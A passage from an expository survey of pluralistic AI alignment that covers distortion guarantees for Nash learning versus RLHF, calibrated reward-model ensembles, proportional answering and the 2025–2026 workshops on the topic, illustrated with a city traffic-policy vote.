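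$$\text{distortion}=\sup_{\text{populations}}\ \frac{\max_{\pi}\,U(\pi)}{U(\pi_{\text{method}})}.$$

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means a method could deliver only a quarter of the possible utility. Everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, which again assumes that researchers can compare them between people.

In this analysis, each person has their own Bradley–Terry model. Person $i$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y)-u_i(y'))\big)$, where $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose what they like. These choices carry some information about strength of feeling, because people choose more consistently, and less randomly, the more they care. As $\eta$ grows, everyone becomes consistent and that information disappears.

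Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

once the number of responses is large, even with unlimited people. An example with $\eta=5$ shows why. Suppose 20 per cent of people give one special answer a utility of 1 and all others 0, while 80 per cent give the special answer 0 and all others 0.1. Every pairwise vote then comes out at almost exactly 50–50, because the minority's consistency offsets the majority's numbers. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but nothing in the votes reveals which answer is special.

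Nash learning achieves this limit exactly, and the proof is short. The logistic curve $\sigma$ is steepest at zero and flattens out. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, this implies

$$\sigma\big(\eta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \eta\,(L\,u-\ell\,v),\qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\eta)-\frac12}{\eta}.$$

$L$ is the curve's slope at zero and $\ell$ its average slope between zero and $\eta$. The Nash policy $\pi$ gets at least half the votes against any permitted policy, including the policy $\pi^\star$ with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over people and responses therefore gives

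$$0\ \le\ \eta\,\big(L\,U(\pi)-\ell\,U(\pi^\star)\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{U(\pi^\star)}{U(\pi)}\le\frac{L}{\ell}=D(\eta).$$

For RLHF without a KL constraint, where the Borda winner takes everything, Gölz and colleagues needed the inequality twice and so could guarantee only $D(\eta)^2$. They also showed that its distortion grows at least as fast as $\eta$, about twice the rate for Nash learning. The bounds give the following guarantees:

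| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning: guaranteed share of the best average | RLHF without a KL constraint: guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 85% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 4% |

With a KL constraint, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with $\eta$. The cause is a mismatch between the responses that raters compared and those the starting model tends to give. Take $\eta=10$ and these utilities:

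| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,998 people | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose all but a tiny share of the comparisons involve answer 3. Answers 1 and 2 both lose nearly every time, but the two enthusiasts give answer 2 slightly more wins, so it gets the higher score. If the starting model almost never gives answer 3, and the constraint prevents training from changing that, RLHF favours answer 2, with an average utility of 0.0002, over answer 1, with an average utility of 0.1. Nash learning compares answers 1 and 2 directly, and answer 1 gets 73 per cent of the votes.

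The example is extreme, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when raters compare responses sampled from the starting model. A method with a good average can also serve minorities badly. It could have a distortion of 1 and still give one group nothing, if that maximises the average.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extended the guarantee to groups. An assistant often has information about its users from their settings or earlier conversations, so it can use different lotteries for different people. If half the users value only one response and half value only another, any single lottery gives an average value of 0.5, while an assistant that can distinguish the two halves gives everyone 1. Separate Nash learning for each group works if the groups don't overlap. But a resident who is over 65, a cyclist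 and a shopkeeper belongs to three groups and can receive only one lottery. Treating every combination as a separate group would create up to $2^K$ learning problems for $K$ groups, most with hardly any data.

Their method learns one policy that depends on all of a user's memberships and satisfies the bound $D(\eta)$ for every group, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups require more. A group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite response that the constraint permits, but the worst case does not improve if membership is unrelated to preferences. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28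 for ordinary Nash learning, so it got about 93 per cent of its benchmark instead of 78.

### Several reward models in proportion

Maximal lotteries and Borda both reduce the city's vote to a single recommendation. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep the disagreement by training several reward models and giving each a weight. This ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the reward models that prefer the first have a combined weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. With reward models $r_1,\dots,r_k$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ that add up to 1, the condition is

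$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y)>r_j(y')\big]=P(y\succ y').$$

In the city example, three reward models are enough:

| Weight | Ranking | Prefers fee to ban | Prefers fee to no change | Prefers no change to ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | A, B, C | no | yes | no |
| 0.30 | C, B, A | yes | no | yes |
| 0.25 | B, C, A | yes | yes | yes |
| Total weight of "yes" | | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

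The totals match the residents' votes exactly, which no set of Bradley–Terry scores could do. Halpern and colleagues measure an ensemble's error by averaging the squared difference between the two sides of the condition. The error here is 0. The best single ranking, with the fee first and the ban last, has an error of 0.165 because it treats votes of 55 and 70 per cent as 100. An ensemble of two rankings, with weight 0.55 on B, C, A and 0.45 on A, B, C, has an error of 0.03.

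Raters do not have to identify themselves, and the developer does not have to sort them into groups. That is an advantage over methods such as *Modular Pluralism*, which start from communities that a designer has chosen. However, the data cannot be used to identify the true groups. Consider a second city in which 15 residents rank the options A, B, C, 30 rank them A, C, B and 55 rank them B, C, A. All three pairwise votes are the same as in the first city, but nobody ranks C, no change, first. An ensemble built on the second city's rankings would be perfectly calibrated to the first. If a model drew one member of that ensemble each time and gave the member's top-ranked answer, it would recommend B, the fee, 55 per cent of the time and never recommend no change. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot show how many people rank a response first, and suggest collecting rankings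 or asking raters for the best of several responses.

Their main theorem is that the ensemble can be small. For an error of at most $\varepsilon$, a number of reward models proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough, regardless of how many people or responses there are. A simple version of the argument draws $k$ people at random and gives each person's reward function a weight of $1/k$. For a pair on which a share $p$ of the population prefers the first response, the share in the sample has an expected squared error of

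$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\le\frac{1}{4k}.$$

The average error over all pairs has the same upper limit, and at least one possible draw must have an error no greater than the average. With 25 reward models, the error is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points. The theorem establishes only that such an ensemble exists. Halpern and colleagues also proved that finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

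Another theorem shows that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, and that doing so worsens calibration by only a limited amount. This result is reassuring only where people mostly agree. A reward model counts as an outlier if its disagreement rate exceeds a chosen multiple (at least two) of the lowest achievable rate, plus a margin. In one of the paper's datasets, the average majority was 63 per cent, so even a reward model that always sided with the majority would disagree with a random rater 37 per cent of the time. Three times that is more than 100 per cent, so a developer who set the multiple at three could never remove anything. Because the test measures how unusual a view is, it can also flag harmless minority opinions.

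Halpern and colleagues build an ensemble by training one reward model at a time. The first learns to predict the vote shares, and each later one learns from the errors that remain, with the weights readjusted after each step. The method needs data in which several people judged the same pair of responses. Four public datasets qualified, though one used model-generated scores in place of raters. On all four, an ensemble of two to four reward models had a lower error on new prompts than any single fixed ranking could achieve, and the gains levelled off at around six. The models in an ensemble also ranked responses differently from one another.

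The comparison favours the ensemble because the single reward model must treat every preference as certain. A Bradley–Terry model also predicts probabilities, and in the city example its error is only 0.0045, far below the 0.165 of the best single ranking. The ensemble's advantage comes later, when optimising a model against several sets of scores preserves several answers instead of pushing it towards one, as strong optimisation against a single set does. Halpern and colleagues didn't test this, because they trained only reward models. To see what a trained assistant might say, they had each reward model choose among 100 sampled responses.

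### Answers in proportion to the population

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) makes proportionality an axiom. It begins with a near tie between two answers. Without a KL penalty, RLHF and Nash learning both give the slightly more popular answer every time. If support moves from 51–49 to 49–51, perhaps only because the developer drew a different sample, the model switches entirely to the other answer, whereas a proportional model's probabilities would move by 2 percentage points.

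With two answers, proportionality is easy to achieve, because the vote share is the share of first choices. With three or more, pairwise votes give only a range for each option's share of first choices. A resident who puts an option first prefers it to every other, so an option cannot have more first choices than it has votes in its worst pairwise contest. In the city's vote, the ban can have at most 45 first choices, the fee 55 and no change 30. Checking all the rankings that fit the votes also gives minimums of 15 for the ban, 25 for the fee and 0 for no change. A developer who has only comparisons and wants a proportional model must choose a point within these ranges. More comparisons would not narrow them, but asking each resident for a first choice would give the exact shares.

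### What to do with an ensemble

A developer that has trained a version of the assistant on each of several reward models must still decide what a user sees. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues list four options: show several outputs side by side as an "Overton-style slate", combine them into a consensus statement, use the version that best matches the user's stated preference, or draw a version at random according to the weights. The 2025 paper had described the same options with reference to the roadmap, classing the slate and the consensus statement as balanced pluralism, matching the user's preference as steerable, and the random draw as distributional. One set of reward models could therefore serve all three forms that Sorensen and colleagues had defined.

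The four possibilities do not automatically meet the 2024 definitions. With the three reward models in the city example, a slate would contain the ban, the fee and no change, satisfying the Overton definition. With the second city's ensemble, which is equally well calibrated, nobody would argue for no change, and the slate would omit it. This can happen because an Overton window depends on which answers are reasonable, and calibration only concerns how many people prefer one response to another.

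A consensus statement has a different purpose, which is to find agreement within a group. Bakker and colleagues had chosen such statements by predicting how strongly each member of a group would agree. An ensemble's members are not real people, so a developer who used this method on them would be seeking agreement between constructed points of view. The developer would also still need a welfare function or a voting rule to pick the statement.

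Matching a version to a user requires knowing which views each version represents. Halpern and colleagues suggest using the version's persona or other descriptive information, but their training method produces unlabelled reward models. Someone would have to inspect the models' choices and describe them, or infer a match from the user's comparisons. One reason the 2025 paper gives for keeping ensembles small is that personalisation risks reinforcing what people already think. With a small ensemble, users choose among a few broad outlooks instead of each getting their own.

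Drawing a version at random is a random dictatorship among the ensemble's members, but it doesn't inherit that rule's guarantee of honesty, because each rater's answers affect the whole ensemble. The survey recommends sampling mainly for creative work, where it counters aligned models' tendency to repeat a few high-scoring responses. Halpern and colleagues wrote in 2025 that for highly contested or sensitive questions, a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than one that mirrors the population. They added that an apparently neutral answer can still be biased in its framing.

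## The workshops of 2025 and 2026

The first pluralistic alignment workshop was held in December 2024 and the second in July 2026, almost 19 months later. In between, researchers presented their work at meetings on broader subjects, including the second workshop on models of human feedback.

### Vancouver, July 2025

The second human feedback workshop took place at ICML on 18 July 2025 and had four invited talks. Matthew Luebbers spoke about teams of people and robots, Valentina Pyatkin about the limits of preferences as feedback, and Gillian Hadfield about what AI alignment can learn from how people align with one another. Natasha Jaques, who co-authored the paper on variational preference learning, spoke about personalisation and pluralistic alignment.

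The programme of ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* lists 60 posters and eight papers marked as oral presentations. Six poster titles mention personalisation and one mentions preference aggregation. No poster title mentions voting or social choice, although Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday, two of the three organisers of the Berkeley meeting, wrote one of the posters with 20 co-authors. That poster, *Full-Stack Alignment*, argues that preference orderings, the usual input to a voting rule, record too little of what people value.

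One talk dealt with culture and language. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Zhang, Smitha Milli and twelve co-authors studied representative samples totalling 15,000 people from five countries. Participants' preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading language models. The researchers also found that the usual ways of collecting comparisons cannot capture this variety, even along two of the main dimensions on which values differ around the world, because the responses that raters compare are too alike.

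For example, suppose a model answering the city's question recommends the fee 90 per cent of the time, the ban 5 per cent and no change 5 per cent. If a developer samples two answers independently, both recommend the fee 81 per cent of the time, and only one pair in 200 compares the ban with no change. Most comparisons then show which wording raters prefer but nothing about their views on cars, and hiring more raters from more countries would not solve this.

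As a remedy, Zhang, Milli and their co-authors propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. Simple prompts asking a model for contrasting answers were enough to help alignment methods learn more about differing preferences. The researchers used this approach to collect almost 200,000 comparisons, which they released as the Community Alignment dataset.

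Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang gave near-identical answers less weight in training. Varying the answers beforehand does more, since no weighting can recover opinions on options that raters never saw. But it may also cause problems, because a deliberately varied set is more likely to contain responses unlike those the starting model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF with a KL constraint can fail badly when raters compare such responses.

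### Aggregation at the same meeting

The one poster with preference aggregation in its title, *Selective Preference Aggregation* by Shreyas Kadekodi, Hayden McTavish and Berk Ustun, proposes a rule that declines to settle some disagreements. Most voting rules try to rank every option, however divided the voters are. A selective ranking puts $y$ above $y'$ only if enough people agree. If $\tau$ is the largest share of dissent that the designer accepts, the requirement is

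$$P(y\succ y')\ \ge\ 1-\tau,\qquad 0\le\tau<\tfrac12.$$

Suppose the 100 residents also vote on slashing drivers' tyres, and all of them rank it last. If the designer accepts 25 per cent dissent, the rule places the ban, the fee and no change above tyre-slashing but leaves those three unordered, because even the clearest majority between any two of them is only 70 to 30. If the designer accepts 45 per cent, the rule returns the full majority order, with the fee first, then no change, the ban and tyre-slashing.

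The first of these rankings looks like an Overton window drawn from votes. It does not count first choices, so the fee would stay in the window even if the survey split it into a low and a high version. But the ranking would poorly define what is reasonable. If 10 residents ranked an option first and the other 90 ranked it last, it would fall below all the others whenever the designer accepted 10 per cent dissent, whatever its merits. The rule also would not help a city choose between two unordered options.

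A complete ranking can hide a near tie between its top entries. In the talk *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen and colleagues reported a test of language model rankings based on Bradley–Terry scores. They estimated how much each vote changed the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again. On data from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, removing two of more than 57,000 votes changed which model came first. Those two votes were chosen for their influence, so two random errors would be unlikely to have the same effect.

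Another poster, *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding* by Seongho Son, William Bankes and colleagues, concerns objectives such as helpfulness and safety. A developer normally fixes their weights in advance. This method instead looks for the weights under which the model does worst, and steers the model's output to do as well as possible against them. In simplified form, with $r_g$ for the score on objective $g$ and weights $w_g$ that add up to 1, it solves

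$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_g w_g\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(y)\big]-\beta^{-1}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The inner minimum counts only the objective with the lowest average score. The formula is therefore the Rawlsian extreme of the welfare functions in the 2024 jury benchmark, applied to objectives instead of jurors.

Take two possible answers:

| | Helpfulness | Safety |
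|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Answer 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With fixed weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, answer 1 scores 0.62 and answer 2 scores 0.54. A strongly optimised model therefore gives answer 1 nearly every time, and its average safety score is about 0.2. If the KL penalty is ignored, a model trained with the worst-case method gives answer 1 one time in eight, which brings average helpfulness and average safety to 0.55 each. The developer no longer has to choose the weights but still has to choose the objectives and put their scores on a common scale. If safety scores ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, helpfulness would be the lower score for both answers, and the model would always give answer 1 because it is more helpful.

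*Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026), a survey that had not been peer reviewed, classes this method as steerable. The category fits loosely, since nobody asks the model for a perspective and the method finds the weights itself. It fits two other papers from the workshop better. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* infers a user's preferences from a small sample of choices, and *LoRe* describes each user's reward model as a mixture of shared ones, much as Freedman later described her jurors.

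### Seoul, July 2026

The second pluralistic alignment workshop was scheduled for 11 July 2026 at ICML in Seoul. Four of its nine organisers, Ruyuan Wan, Maarten Sap, Dongyeop Kang and Amy Zhang, had also organised the first. Taylor Sorensen, lead author of the roadmap, and Liwei Jiang, lead author of *Artificial Hivemind*, joined the committee. Mitchell Gordon moved from organiser to invited speaker. *Pluralistic Alignment @ ICML 2026 Workshop* also listed talks by Alice Oh of KAIST, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Xiaoyuan Yi of Microsoft Research Asia. The advance schedule allotted 45 minutes to each talk, 45 minutes to a panel and 90 minutes to posters.

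*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026), a paper for this workshop, objects that the roadmap and the work on voting rules both start from a list of answers. It distinguishes outcome pluralism, in which a system produces, steers or approximates diverse outputs, from procedural pluralism, in which affected people have a say over a system's categories, evidence, aggregation, evaluation and revision. The three verbs in the first definition match the Overton, steerable and distributional forms quite closely, so by this distinction the whole 2024 framework is about outcome pluralism.

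The paper's main concern is "ontological flattening", the conversion of a contested, local matter into a technical category that designers then treat as neutral. Its examples come from urban planning and computer vision. Suppose a planner shows residents two images of a redesigned street and asks which is more inclusive. A wheelchair user may judge by the kerbs, a parent by the traffic and a teenager by whether the police are likely to move people on. The images may not show any of these things reliably, and the dataset records only that 55 people chose the first image and 45 the second. A model could reproduce that split exactly, or a voting rule could combine the votes without violating any axiom, but neither would show that the residents had used different criteria.

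To prevent this, the paper proposes Pluralistic Lifecycle Governance, a qualitative framework for documenting and contesting decisions throughout a system's life. It covers whose knowledge counts and who has authority, as well as openness about categories, plural evaluation, and accountability over time. The proposal addresses what Kasirzadeh called second-order choices in 2024, and usefully extends them to the wording of the question. But residents who gain a say over categories will disagree about those too. Someone would then need a rule for combining their views on what "inclusive" means, so procedural pluralism moves the aggregation problem to an earlier stage without removing it.

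Kazeev and Phan worry that developers will give too much weight to what people happen to think, whereas *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* warns that developers may not find out what people think.

### What the calls for papers asked for

The organisers of these meetings treated aggregation quite differently in their calls for papers:

| Workshop | Topics listed | Place of aggregation | Is social choice named? |
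|---|---|---|---|
| Models of Human Feedback, 2024 | 9 | One of the topics | Yes, in the organisers' abstract |
| Models of Human Feedback, 2025 | 10 | The example given for computational social choice | Yes, as a topic |
| Pluralistic Alignment, 2026 | 14 | With consensus, under social sciences | No |
| PlurVA-LLM, 2026 | 8 | Absent | No |

The first two calls differed only slightly. The call for the ICML 2025 Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment still invited work on social choice, alongside behavioural economics, robotics and AI-generated feedback. However, the shorter abstract on ICML's site no longer listed social choice among the fields the organisers hoped to bring together.

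The Seoul organisers sorted their topics under philosophy, machine learning, human–computer interaction, social sciences, policy studies and applications. They put "methods for achieving consensus and different forms of aggregation" under social sciences, and training methods and disagreement among annotators under machine learning. The division is convenient for a call, but it separates training a reward model from aggregating preferences, which the Borda theorem had connected. Voting theorists could still have submitted papers, since the list was not exhaustive. ICML's *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* also mentions drawing on governance mechanisms and consensus-building, and the call invited work on democratic processes.

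Social choice researchers had their own meetings by then, which may be one reason the Seoul call did not name the field. The *Preliminary Programme for Thursday February 26 @IASEAI (UNESCO building)*, for a 2026 social choice workshop in Paris, includes Hollender and Kraiczy's work on unanimity and a talk on relaxing Arrow's axioms by degrees. According to *About the Workshop*, a workshop at the IJCAI conference in Bremen that August invited papers on both voting and RLHF. SC4AI has announced that the Berkeley series will next meet in Montréal in February 2027.

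The two groups overlap. The Paris programme lists Smitha Milli and Maximilian Nickel, who had worked on the Community Alignment dataset, as co-authors with Ariel Procaccia of a talk on using social choice to represent viewpoints when a model answers. A researcher who looked only at the pluralistic alignment workshops would therefore underestimate how much the two lines of work have converged.

### A shared task for three countries

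The First Workshop on Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs (PlurVA-LLM) is planned for the 2026 conference of AACL, the Asia-Pacific chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). ACL lists it for 10 November in Zhuhai, China. The organisers intend to hold a shared task, a competition in which teams test their systems on the same problems.

The task tests whether models can make value judgements that fit local standards in China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. The Chinese part uses dilemmas from daily life, the Indonesian part uses dilemmas based on Pancasila, the five principles of the Indonesian state, and the Sri Lankan part uses judgements in English and Sinhala. Another track tests whether a model aligned with one value system can adapt to another instead of defaulting to a single generic norm. Teams may use fine-tuning, prompts, or agents with tools.

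In the terms of the 2024 framework, this mostly tests steerable pluralism, with countries as the attributes. Its standards come from the countries themselves, which is an advantage over tests that translate American questions. But like the OpinionQA test in *Modular Pluralism*, it would reward stereotyping if only the majority's answer counted as correct. Pancasila makes this harder to avoid, because people who accept all five principles can still disagree about how they apply. If the organisers recorded how local annotators divided on each dilemma, they could also score distributional pluralism.

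### What a workshop programme can show

Shetty and colleagues cite dedicated workshops as a sign that pluralistic alignment has attracted significant attention. The workshops are reasonable but limited evidence of this, because a workshop shows only that a group of researchers proposed it and a conference accepted it, and ICML accepted 44 workshops in 2026. Somewhat better evidence is that the Seoul organisers reported a high volume of submissions and therefore required each paper to supply a reviewer.

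A list of accepted papers is weaker evidence of their quality or effect. The organisers of the 2025 human feedback workshop kept the lenient reviewing policy of 2024. Both ICML workshops were non-archival, so they published no proceedings and authors could submit the same work elsewhere. The Community Alignment paper, for example, later appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations. A combined count of workshop and conference papers may therefore include one project twice, and it is not clear from a later citation whether its author first found the work at a workshop. PlurVA-LLM's *Call for Papers* for the AACL meeting, by contrast, offers an archival track with publication in the ACL Anthology.

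Workshop lists also omit papers that go straight to a main conference, such as the roadmap. AIDAS Lab's *VALUEFLOW has been selected for an oral presentation at ICML 2026* (2026) announced another, on measuring the values in a model's text and steering them to a chosen intensity.

Citations are more direct evidence of influence, but a paper can cite the roadmap and still change the meaning of its terms. Shetty and colleagues adopt the roadmap's three forms and nearly all its notation, but they define a reasonable answer as one that the majority of the population would agree upon. The roadmap's definition requires agreement only from significant parts of the population. If agreement means a first choice, none of the three options for the city centre has a majority, so the Overton window is empty under the majority definition.
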